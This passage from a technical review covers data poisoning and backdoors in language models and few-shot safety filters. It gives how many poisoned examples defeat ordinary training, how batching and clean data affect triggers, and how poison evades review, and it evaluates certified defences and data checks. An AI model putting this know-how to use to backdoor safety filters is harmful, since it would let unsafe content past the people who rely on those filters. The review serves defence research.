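The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the model has to learn. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with roughly 420,000 in those 250 documents. Its largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of prompts with one type of trigger, but on only about 10% with another.

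### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta chat model, to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger followed them. They varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and showed the model each example once. For a given number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data made little difference. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model answered 96% of harmful questions that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

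The clearest counts come from an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The number of poisoned examples needed depended much more on how the model was trained. With 1,000 training examples, raising GPT-3.5's learning rate sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number also depended on the order of the examples. When all the poison came at the end of Llama's training, 100 poisoned examples worked well but 20 did not, and fewer were enough if the model had first been trained on 1,000 examples instead of 10,000. Clean examples that came after the poison gradually removed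 the backdoor. The near-constant count therefore holds for poison mixed evenly through the data.

These models learned when to refuse rather than how to classify text. In the Llama experiments, the number of harmful questions with a correct refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and all the additional clean data was harmless text. As a filter's dataset grows, it would normally also gain correctly labelled unsafe texts, and these experiments don't show whether that would make the attack harder.

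In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in sets of 1,000 to 10,000, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also matched refusals to poisoned examples, so their replication leaves the same gap. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied filters in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, research from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough in training sets of roughly 8,000 to 33,000.

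### Repeated passes and crowded batches

Developers often make several training passes over a small dataset, so the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of how often the model trains on them.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained 12 open models for six passes on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison taught the models to include a chosen name, place, animal or year in their answers on one kind of writing task. The attack succeeded 39% of the time on average, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. Ten examples over six passes make 60 exposures, which is within the range that GPT-3.5 needed in a single pass. The tasks differ too much to establish a common threshold, but the result shows how repetition can make up for having few examples.

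More passes had a larger effect in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), where a clean student model learned from the feedback of a teacher model that already had a backdoor. With 10 poisoned prompts and 1,000 clean ones, the attack success rate was near zero after eight passes and about 67% after 16. When the teacher was larger than the student, the same 10 prompts had almost no effect even after 16 passes. Since the teacher supplied the bad behaviour, these numbers don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

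Too many training passes can also weaken a backdoor. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a backdoor planted in one model with five poisoned examples succeeded over 90% of the time after four passes, but only about 25% of the time after ten. The researchers suspect that the model memorised the five examples and stopped relying on the trigger they shared. A few-shot filter trained for dozens of passes could behave the same way.

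How poisoned examples are grouped into batches also matters. Training normally updates a model's weights once per batch, so ten poisoned examples in one batch affect one update, while ten in separate batches affect ten. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing the pretraining of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, with poison making up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. The researchers suggest that the attack requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples, though they haven't tested that explanation directly.

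They expect such crowding to be rare in realistic attacks on large datasets. In a few-shot filter it's hard to avoid. Suppose 4 of 52 training examples are poisoned and each batch contains 16 examples drawn at random. The probability that a batch contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − (36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (52 × 51 × 50 × 49) ≈ 78%

Over 200 training steps, about 157 updates would include a poisoned example. If the same four examples were in a set of 1,000, only about 13 would. So if a developer fixes the number of steps, adding clean data reduces the number of poisoned updates, and the share of poisoned examples matters. This is consistent with the fine-tuning results above, where the model went through the whole set once, so a larger set meant more steps.

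### Exceptions in both directions

Clean data can even make an attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to teach it to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. On their own, the examples had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time. Training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps did not produce this behavior.

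Their explanation is that in the poisoned examples the trigger always appears together with the task, so the model can't tell which of them the behaviour belongs to. Clean examples of the same task settle the question. In a simple regression model of this, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03, and 100,000 closely matched clean examples raise it to 0.76. No amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/p), so the number of poisoned examples still sets the ceiling.

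Clarke and colleagues also tested an image classifier, which is closer to a filter. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained network then classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, with or without extra clean data. For 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had no poisoned examples, the patch worked 9.8% of the time, rising to 60.5% when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data. By analogy, an attacker who poisons fraud examples could get fraud through without extra clean data, but adding clean data might make the trigger work on other types of harm too.

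Other results suggest that the share matters. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on preference data for chatbots in which poison shares below about 5% failed to produce a backdoor that worked whatever the prompt. The share also seems to determine how much a model worsens overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a language model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of the poison share. An attacker who wants to make a filter worse at everything would then need more poison as the dataset grows, unlike one who wants a backdoor.

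### Down to a few dozen examples

Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for a reliable backdoor in Lelle's filter. They would make up a third of the training set if a developer had 50 clean examples, and half with 25. An attacker probably wouldn't need that many. Ten out of 48 examples were usually enough for the backdoor based on prompt wording, although the attacker there controlled the prompt. If attacks on large datasets took more poisoned examples than a developer's whole training set contains, that is therefore no reason to think the smaller set is safe.

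Using that many poisoned examples could also expose the attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again decided whether the backdoor took hold. It never did with fewer than about 750, even when they made up 49% of the set. This also shows how much the threshold varies between tasks. But whether the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the balance between clean and poisoned examples. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned than clean examples.

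In the forty-example filter, 25 unsafe texts that contain a trigger and are labelled "safe" would outnumber the 20 correctly labelled unsafe texts. If the agent results carry over, the filter would probably also pass unsafe texts that lack the trigger, and an ordinary test would reveal the problem. So even if the number of poisoned examples determines whether the trigger works, their share limits how many an attacker can use in a small set without being noticed.

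### How a fixed count fits with N/n

In the lethal dose conjecture, the tolerance for poisoned examples, N/n, grows with the training set. In experiments, extra data seems to make ordinary training almost no more tolerant. The two are compatible because the conjecture describes the best possible defence, while the experiments tested standard training.

Clean examples do little to counter poisoning in standard training because they usually don't contain the trigger. A model that learns to flag unsafe text except when the trigger is present can classify every clean example without the trigger correctly, whether there are 1,000 or 100,000. Training also rewards the model for fitting the few poisoned examples, since it doesn't distinguish them from clean ones.

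In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) mathematically compare a linear classifier on fixed features with a model that can learn a new feature to detect the trigger. If the share of poisoned examples falls by a factor of 100, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, while the other model needs one only about three times as strong. This suggests that a probe on a fixed model may be harder to backdoor than a filter whose internal features change in training, unless the fixed model already represents the trigger clearly. The theory still implies that a trigger of constant strength requires a constant share of poisoned examples, not a fixed number.

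The table compares the two rules for a filter that needs 20 clean examples to judge a typical text, assuming that 50 poisoned examples defeat ordinary training. Both figures are illustrative.

| Training set (N) | Best possible tolerance, N/20 | Share made up by 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05% |

The two rules meet at about 1,000 examples. Above that, ordinary training fails with far less poison than the conjecture's limit, and a better training method could in principle withstand 100 times as much in the largest set. Below it, the conjecture's limit is stricter, so a fixed count of 50 can't be used to judge the safety of a filter trained on 80 examples. Given Suya and colleagues' objection, though, a backdoor that only adds examples and has to work on many texts may take more than four poisoned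 examples.

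## Voting and trimming defences with a guaranteed tolerance

Ordinary training offers little protection against poison, but some other ways of building a classifier have a certified tolerance, a number of poisoned examples that provably cannot change a given verdict. The proof covers every attack of that size, including ones not yet invented. Two of these methods work with a few dozen examples. One splits the examples among many small classifiers that vote, and the other ignores the most extreme examples.

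### Twelve voters with four examples each

The voting method, called partition voting earlier, comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. The developer assigns each example to a group by a fixed rule that looks only at the text, such as turning the text into a number and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of groups.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
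3. Each classifier votes on a new text, and the majority decides.

The rule must assign each example to a group based only on its text, so that adding or removing one example can't move any of the others. If the developer assigned examples in order of arrival, one extra example at the start would push every later one into a different group. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each group and fixed the random seeds.

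Suppose a filter has 48 examples in 12 groups of four. A poisoned example can affect only the classifier trained on its own group, and the proof assumes the worst, that one bad example gives the attacker that classifier's vote. If the vote on a fraud post is 12 to 0 for "unsafe", five corrupted groups reduce it to 7 to 5 and the verdict stands. A sixth produces a tie. A 9 to 3 verdict survives two corrupted groups and ties at three. In general, a verdict with a votes for it and b against it survives

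⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

corrupted groups, where t is 1 if a tie would go against the verdict and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Settling ties as "unsafe" therefore lets an unsafe verdict tolerate one more corrupted group. The developer could go further and pass a text only if at least ten of the 12 classifiers vote "safe". The table shows how many groups could be corrupted without changing each verdict.

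| Clean vote | Ties count as safe | Ties count as unsafe | Ten safe votes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 for unsafe | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 to 3 for unsafe | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 to 0 for safe | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The stricter rule makes it much harder to get fraud through, but it also lets an attacker block harmless posts more easily and causes more false positives when nobody is attacking.

A flipped label or an added example corrupts one group, but a rewritten text can corrupt two because the new wording may belong in a different group. If a tie would overturn the verdict, a 12 to 0 vote therefore survives five flipped labels but only two rewritten texts.

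The developer can use the guarantee even if the training set may already contain poison. If the vote is 12 to 0, training on clean examples would have produced the same verdict, as long as the attacker corrupted at most five groups.

### The price of small groups

Each of the 12 voters learns from only four of the 48 examples. If half of the examples are unsafe and the split is random, each group has an 11% chance of containing only safe or only unsafe texts, so on average this will happen to more than one voter. Balancing the groups by label would undermine the guarantee, since flipping one label could then move other examples between groups.

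Splitting the examples among voters weakens detection most for rare types of harm. If four of the examples concern fraud, at most four voters are trained on any fraud, and the other eight must detect it from its similarity to other harms or from what the model learned in pretraining. A 12-to-0 vote on fraud is therefore most likely when the pretrained model could detect fraud almost as well without the examples.

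Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. In one version, each voter learned from scratch on its own group. In the other, the attacker could change only labels, so all voters could safely share features learned from all the pictures without their labels. The median tolerance is the largest attack under which at least half of the test pictures were still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

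| | 50 groups | 250 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures per group | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| From scratch: accuracy of one voter | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| From scratch: accuracy of the vote | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| From scratch: median tolerance, in pictures added or removed | 9 | 5 | none |
| Shared features: accuracy of one voter | 89% | 86% | 76% |
| Shared features: accuracy of the vote | 91% | 90% | 89% |
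| Shared features: median tolerance, in flipped labels | 25 | 124 | 392 |

The last column is the most relevant to few-shot filters, because 50 pictures in ten classes is about five per class. Voters trained on that few pictures were nearly useless when trained from scratch but good enough when they used shared features. A simple classifier on top of a fixed language model resembles the shared-feature version, so partition voting has a reasonable chance of working with small groups of texts, though that depends on the policy. On Wu and Wei's harder data, even a large model's probe was far from its best performance with 32 labels, and a voter with four would presumably do worse.

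The shared-features version also made the groups equal in size by sorting the texts or pictures and assigning them to groups in turn. This is safe only if the attacker can't add or change the texts or pictures. Otherwise the developer must use the fixed rule, which gives groups that average four examples but can vary in size.

If the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues holds, partition voting with data-efficient voters already tolerates nearly as much poisoning as any defence can. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee somewhat by using each example to train several voters, a method called finite aggregation.

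### Dropping the most extreme distances

Trimming lets the filter use all of its examples at once. Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, designed such a defence for classifiers built from a few examples per class on top of a pretrained model. The model turns the new text and every example into vectors, and FCert measures the distance from the new text to each example. Within each class, it sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, drops m at each end and averages the rest:

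R = (d₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + d₍K₋ₘ₎) / (K − 2m)

The class with the smallest R wins. At least one distance must remain, so m can be at most (K − 1)/2.

Suppose a fraud post lies at distances 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 from nine unsafe examples. The plain average is 3.4. FCert drops the three smallest and three largest distances and averages the remaining 3, 3 and 4, which gives 3.3. If an attacker replaces the three closest examples with texts at a distance of 100, the plain average rises to 36, while FCert averages 4, 5 and 5, which gives 4.7.

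Wang and colleagues proved that an attacker does the most damage to the predicted class by turning its smallest distances into its largest. This moves the window of sorted distances being averaged up one place per poisoned example, so three examples move it up three places. For the competing class, the attacker turns the largest distances into the smallest, which moves the window down. The verdict is guaranteed if the predicted class's highest possible average is still below the competing class's lowest.

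Suppose the post's distances to nine safe examples are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, with a trimmed average of 7. Three poisoned safe examples can lower that average to 5.7. Since 4.7 is less than 5.7, the filter still flags the post even if three examples in each class, six of the 18 in total, are poisoned. Without trimming, a single example moved from 2 to 100 would raise the unsafe average to 14.3 and let the post through.

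The protection ends abruptly when the attacker poisons more examples in one class than FCert drops at each end. A bad distance then enters the average, and the attacker can make it as large as the distance measure allows. Dropping four at each end would leave only the median, and the verdict here would survive any four poisoned examples in total. In the researchers' tests, dropping more distances increased the guaranteed tolerance with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

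### How FCert performed

Wang and colleagues tested FCert on three image collections: bird species (CUB200-2011), everyday objects (CIFAR-FS) and a subset of ImageNet (tieredImageNet). The vectors came from two pretrained models, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. The default task had five classes with five examples each, and other tests used ten classes with ten examples each and 15 classes with 15 each. The default test covered only 100 pictures, so each picture counted for one percentage point.

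Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier provably gets right despite a given amount of poison. FCert had higher certified accuracy than partition voting, random-subset voting and nearest-neighbour voting. It was about as fast as ordinary few-shot methods and, without poison, about as accurate.

In one test with an actual attack, the protection ended suddenly. The bird classifier had 15 examples for each of 15 species and dropped the five smallest and five largest distances. Its accuracy was 98% without poison, 97% with two poisoned examples per species and 94% with four. Accuracy fell to 54% with six poisoned examples per species and to zero with eight, which is more than half of each class.

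FCert also did better than the alternatives on text, in tests that used vectors from Google's PaLM 2 and from OpenAI to classify posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions on 20 topics. But sorting posts by topic is probably easier than applying a safety policy, because posts on one topic tend to share vocabulary.

Safety filters pose another problem for FCert because their "unsafe" class usually mixes several types of harm. In the forty-example filter from earlier, a new fraud post is close to four of the 20 unsafe examples and may be far from the other 16. Dropping the four smallest distances would discard the examples that show the post is fraud. The developer could make fraud its own class, but with four examples FCert can drop only the smallest and largest distances, so the guarantee covers one poisoned fraud example.

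A written description of each class can help because the attacker can't change it. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines the trimmed distances with the input's distance to a short description such as "a photo of a dog". On tieredImageNet with three poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. A written policy might help a text filter in the same way, though the study covered only images and linked documents.

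Lai and colleagues also calculated a collective guarantee, which takes into account that an attacker must use the same poisoned examples against every input. With four poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, at least 94% of a group of test pictures would keep their correct verdicts, compared with 37% for FCert's picture-by-picture guarantee. Some of the difference comes from the written descriptions. A collective guarantee is a better measure of a filter's overall error rate, but it is less reassuring to a developer worried about one particular post.

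### Random subsets and random label flips

Bagging is a form of voting in which each voter learns from a random sample of the examples, drawn with replacement. One example can influence many voters, but most voters never see it. If m of 48 examples are poisoned and each voter draws four, the share of voters with no poison is

(1 − m/48)⁴

The share of voters whose samples contain no poison is 53% with seven poisoned examples and 48% with eight. A unanimous verdict therefore survives seven, even if every voter with a poisoned sample changes its vote. The 12-group vote survived only five or six because an attacker could put each poisoned example in a different group, whereas random draws sometimes put several in the same sample.

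The disadvantages of bagging are that the developer needs hundreds or thousands of voters instead of 12, and that the guarantee holds only with high probability, because nobody can train every possible voter. In FCert's tests, bagging with 1,000 voters took about 14 milliseconds per picture, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for partition voting. Levine and Feizi also report a larger median tolerance for their own method on the standard image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10.

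Randomised smoothing protects against label flips by adding random flips. In principle, the developer reverses each training label with some fixed probability, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats this many times to find the most common verdict. A few flips by an attacker then make little difference, since random flipping produces similar training sets anyway. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2020 that for linear classifiers the developer can calculate the outcome without training all these versions. Their method tolerated a median of 175 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 392 for partition voting with shared features.

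Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combined bagging with random noise added to the training images, their labels and the image being classified. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks, which include typical safety filtering. On the easiest task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the guarantees held with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned, which would be fewer than two examples for a filter trained on 48. But the method required training 1,000 to 10,000 models, and Rose and Oprea tested it only on images.

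### Voters that withstand more than one flip

Partition voting assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a vote, which is often too pessimistic. If each of the 12 voters changed its vote only after two of its four labels were flipped, an attacker would need 12 flips instead of six to turn a 12 to 0 result into a tie.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* uses this to prove larger tolerances. It calculates how many flips each voter can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would turn enough voters to change the result. With one kind of strongly regularised classifier, which limits the influence of individual examples, ten groups on CIFAR-10 gave a median tolerance of 219 flips, while 1,000 groups gave 173. The difference was much greater on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 356 flips for 12 groups and 82 for 1,200.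 When regularisation was weak, using more groups increased the tolerance.

In several tests, a single classifier trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than a vote among classifiers of the same kind, each trained on part of the data. This is consistent with the forty-example filter, where class averages withstood 19 flips, whereas a vote among 12 groups cannot guarantee tolerance of more than six under the usual assumption, however far apart the classes are.

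A developer of a small filter might therefore do better to train one stable classifier and calculate its tolerance exactly. The paper dismisses an older exact method because it becomes impractical beyond a few hundred examples, but a few-shot filter has far fewer. The calculation is exact for support vector machines and only approximate for neural networks of ordinary width. The guarantee covers flipped labels, not added or rewritten texts.

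### Language models and prompts

Voting also works with tuned language models. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 groups of 100 and used LoRA to tune a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each group. The tuned models then voted on which of 150 tools to call. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untuned model. The median tolerance was 249 poisoned examples, almost the maximum possible with 500 voters, so the voters were nearly unanimous on at least half of the requests.

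Training all 500 voters took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but does not reduce the computation. Tuning only the last three layers let the voters share the earlier ones and made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median tolerance to 163. A filter with 12 voters would need far less computation.

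Much of Ghitu and Wicker's paper deals with long answers, where changing one word can alter everything after it. A filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't have this problem, so the ordinary voting guarantee applies to it directly. They also mention earlier voting and smoothing methods that guarantee protection against triggers in text classification.

A similar guarantee is possible when the examples are in a prompt. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes a defence for chatbots that look up documents before answering. The defence divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group and combines the answers so that a few corrupted passages can't decide the outcome. A developer could do the same with labelled examples by putting four in each of 12 prompts and taking a vote. The proof for partition voting would still hold if the model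 always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Groups whose examples all have the same label would be a serious weakness, though, because some models in Liu's experiments stopped using the missing label.

### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees assume that the pretrained model is sound. The voters in a few-shot filter usually all build on the same model, so an inherited backdoor can flip all 12 votes at once. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against triggers, but only if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. When the base model is compromised, a fraud post with the trigger may pass by 12 votes to 0 even if every example is clean, and the certificate would then report the highest possible tolerance for this wrong verdict.

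Other shared steps can break the guarantee too. If the developer tunes one soft prompt on all 48 examples before dividing them, or uses one set of labels to decide when each voter should stop training, a single bad example can influence every voter. Generating variants of each example, as Rapid Response does, causes the same problem, because the variants of one poisoned submission could end up in several groups. The developer would have to keep all the variants of a submission in one group and count them as one example.

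An attacker may also exceed the tolerance. Ten poisoned examples placed at random among the 48 would land in about seven of the 12 groups, enough to overturn a unanimous verdict in the worst case. The guarantee gives no protection if every group contains a poisoned example.

Voting may still help in practice. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of preference data to push a chosen name into a chatbot's answers, then divided the data among 20 voters, so that every voter trained on some poisoned examples. The attack's success rate was as high as 49% on single models but below 6% on the vote. Each voter's data had the same share of poison as the single model's but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which may partly explain the lower rate.

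A guaranteed accuracy of zero may also reflect the number of voters more than the quality of the classifier. Suya and colleagues cite a voting method with 1,200 voters that could not guarantee any correct verdicts on MNIST with 1% of the examples poisoned. That 1% is 600 examples, and 1,200 voters can't guarantee a tolerance above 600 however well they perform.

A high tolerance does not mean the verdict is right. A third of the tool calls in Ghitu and Wicker's main test were wrong before any attack. If 12 voters have no examples of a new kind of fraud and all classify it as safe, the guarantee protects that mistake as firmly as it would a correct verdict. A few correctly labelled examples of the fraud may therefore not be enough to change it.

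## Checking the examples and testing the trained filter

Voting and trimming limit the damage from a few poisoned examples without finding them. A developer can also look for poisoning by reading the examples before training or testing the filter afterwards. The clearest advantage of a small training set is that one person can read all of it. At half a minute each, 80 examples take 40 minutes, while 30,000 would take 250 hours.

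### Reading a sample or the whole set

The owner of a large set can realistically read only a sample. If m of N examples are poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned example is

1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When a reviewer reads 20 of 80 examples and four are poisoned, this gives

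1 − (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 69%

Suppose that 30 of 30,000 examples are poisoned, about the number that Bowers and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor in sets of that size. A reviewer who reads 200 examples has only an 18% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 1,150 to reach 69%.

The owner of the small set has little reason to stop at 20 examples. Reading 40 raises the chance of seeing a poisoned one to 94%, and reading all 80 makes it certain. If only one of the 80 is poisoned, a sample of 20 would include it just a quarter of the time.

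Seeing a poisoned example helps only if the reviewer recognises it. A reviewer who recognises each poisoned example with probability q, and reads all 80 examples, will catch at least one of the four poisoned ones with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴. That is 94% when q is 0.5 but 34% when q is 0.1.

For several of the attacks described so far, q should be high. Lelle's poison consisted of obvious attacks marked as benign, and the Omission Attack put harmless requests in the unsafe class. For clean-label poison such as ProAttack's, q may be close to zero, because the reviewer would have to notice that the examples of one class share some irrelevant feature. This is easier with 80 texts than with 30,000.

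### When honest labellers disagree

How easily a flipped label goes unnoticed depends on how much honest labellers usually agree. Researchers often measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Mozes and colleagues had three experts label 150 answers to controversial questions. The experts judged whether each answer covered multiple perspectives, was neutral and was well explained. Their overall agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72, which the researchers consider strong for such a subjective task. If two labels are equally common, two people labelling at random would disagree half the time, so an alpha of 0.72 means that two experts disagree on about 0.28 × 50% = 14% of the answers. Agreement was highest on neutrality (0.79) and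 lowest on whether an answer was well explained (0.59). Mozes and colleagues say alpha is typically 0.4 to 0.6 for crowdsourced labels of online toxicity, which on the same assumption means disagreement on 20% to 30% of texts.

Suppose a second person independently relabels 80 examples, four of them with flipped labels, and is as consistent as those experts. They would disagree with about 11 of the 76 unflipped labels and with three or four of the flipped ones. The developer could not detect an attack from the number of disagreements, but could discuss all 14 or so texts in an afternoon.

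Taking the majority label from three labellers, as Mozes and colleagues did, gives better protection, because one hostile labeller can then decide a label only when the other two disagree. At the same level of agreement, the other two would disagree on about 11 of the 80 texts, nearly all of them borderline. The three flipped labels that let all fraud through the forty-example filter would be outvoted if the other two labellers recognised the fraud. Labelling every text three times takes 240 judgements for a set of 80, but 90,000 for a set of 30,000.

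A language model that reads the written policy can provide another check with little effort. It should do best on obvious harms and worst on arbitrary house rules, which most need examples. If the filter is built on the same model, a backdoor in that model could cause errors in both.

### Software that looks for label errors

Software for finding label errors typically trains a classifier on some of the examples, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags examples whose given label differs from a confident prediction. This works well for scattered mistakes but can fail when an attacker flips labels in a coordinated way.

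The three-nearest-neighbours filter shows how. It has four fraud examples, and the software checks each of them against the other three:

| Fraud labels flipped | Flipped labels flagged | Correct fraud labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

If one of the four labels is flipped, the software finds the error. If two are flipped, it flags all four examples, so the flags don't show which labels are wrong. If three are flipped, it flags only the remaining correct label, and a developer who accepted the correction would complete the attack. The flags are still useful if a person reads the flagged text and similar examples before changing anything.

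A related approach removes the examples that are hardest for the model to learn, on the theory that poison contradicts the rest of the data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on a Llama model with 10,000 training examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Removing the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, no better than removing half at random. Refusals were easier for the model to learn than full answers, so the poison didn't stand out.

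### Keeping records

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes targeted poisoning as notoriously difficult to defend against. It mostly recommends ordinary security practices: controlling who can change the training data, checking the data, and keeping records showing where it came from and whether anyone has altered it.

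For a few dozen examples, a spreadsheet could hold most of this information. Each row would give an example's text, its source, who labelled it and when, and every later change. The developer can also calculate a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code based on its contents, and store it where people who edit the examples can't access it. If anyone changes the file, its new hash won't match the stored one.

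With such records, a reviewer who finds one poisoned example can immediately reread everything else from the same person or account. The developer can also retrain the filter repeatedly, leaving out a different contributor's examples each time, to see which verdicts depend on one person. This is quick with so little data. The comparison could expose the fraud attack if the test set includes some fraud, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

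### Poison that survives automatic review

Large datasets need automatic review, but until recently few researchers tested whether poisoned examples would survive it. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) points out that most earlier studies assumed the poisoned examples would reach the training set.

The newer results are mostly discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset, then applied three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations detected none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

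*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested filters that developers use to clean text collected from the web. For three published sets of poisoned texts, the share that passed the filters was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for a comparable clean set. One set contained film reviews with a rare word as the trigger. A filter for improbable text removed slightly more of these than of clean reviews. However, the three complete cleaning pipelines tested don't use that filter, and they removed no more of the poisoned reviews than of the clean ones. These tools measure how well written a text is, so there is little reason to expect them to detect a false label.

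Automatic review can catch poisoned examples that the attacker hasn't disguised. *Winter Soldier* (2025) made no attempt to disguise its poisoned texts, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe the hardest case for reviewers in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to favour a particular person, country or religion while writing short answers to everyday requests, and then removed every answer with a detectable reference to that target. Models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The poison survived 11 defences, including a reviewing model that had a full description of the attack and another model that rewrote every answer. Some of these defences did stop more conventional attacks. A classifier trained to recognise the poison was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random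 guessing among its five classes.

This attack is probably much less dangerous for a safety filter. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number, so 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The attack also worked far better on requests with many possible answers. A filter learns to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves almost no room for a hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues recommend both recording where data came from and testing the trained model.

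### Tests after training

Most published backdoor defences examine or repair a model that has already been trained. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers and found that nearly 60% of the defences worked this way, while 33% changed the training process. Fewer than 5% checked the data beforehand or combined several stages. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on the small images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few had been tested against clean-label attacks. Selected defences performed substantially worse when Abad and colleagues tried them on harder data and against stealthier attacks.

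Researchers usually assume the defender has trusted clean examples that weren't used in training, but a developer with 40 examples in total may have none to spare.

### Masking words, with the clean examples as a reference

*Masking-differential prompting* was designed for this shortage. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced it for a developer whose few examples are clean but whose pretrained model contains a backdoor. It checks each text as it reaches the classifier, on the theory that hiding the trigger will change the model's response much more than hiding any other word:

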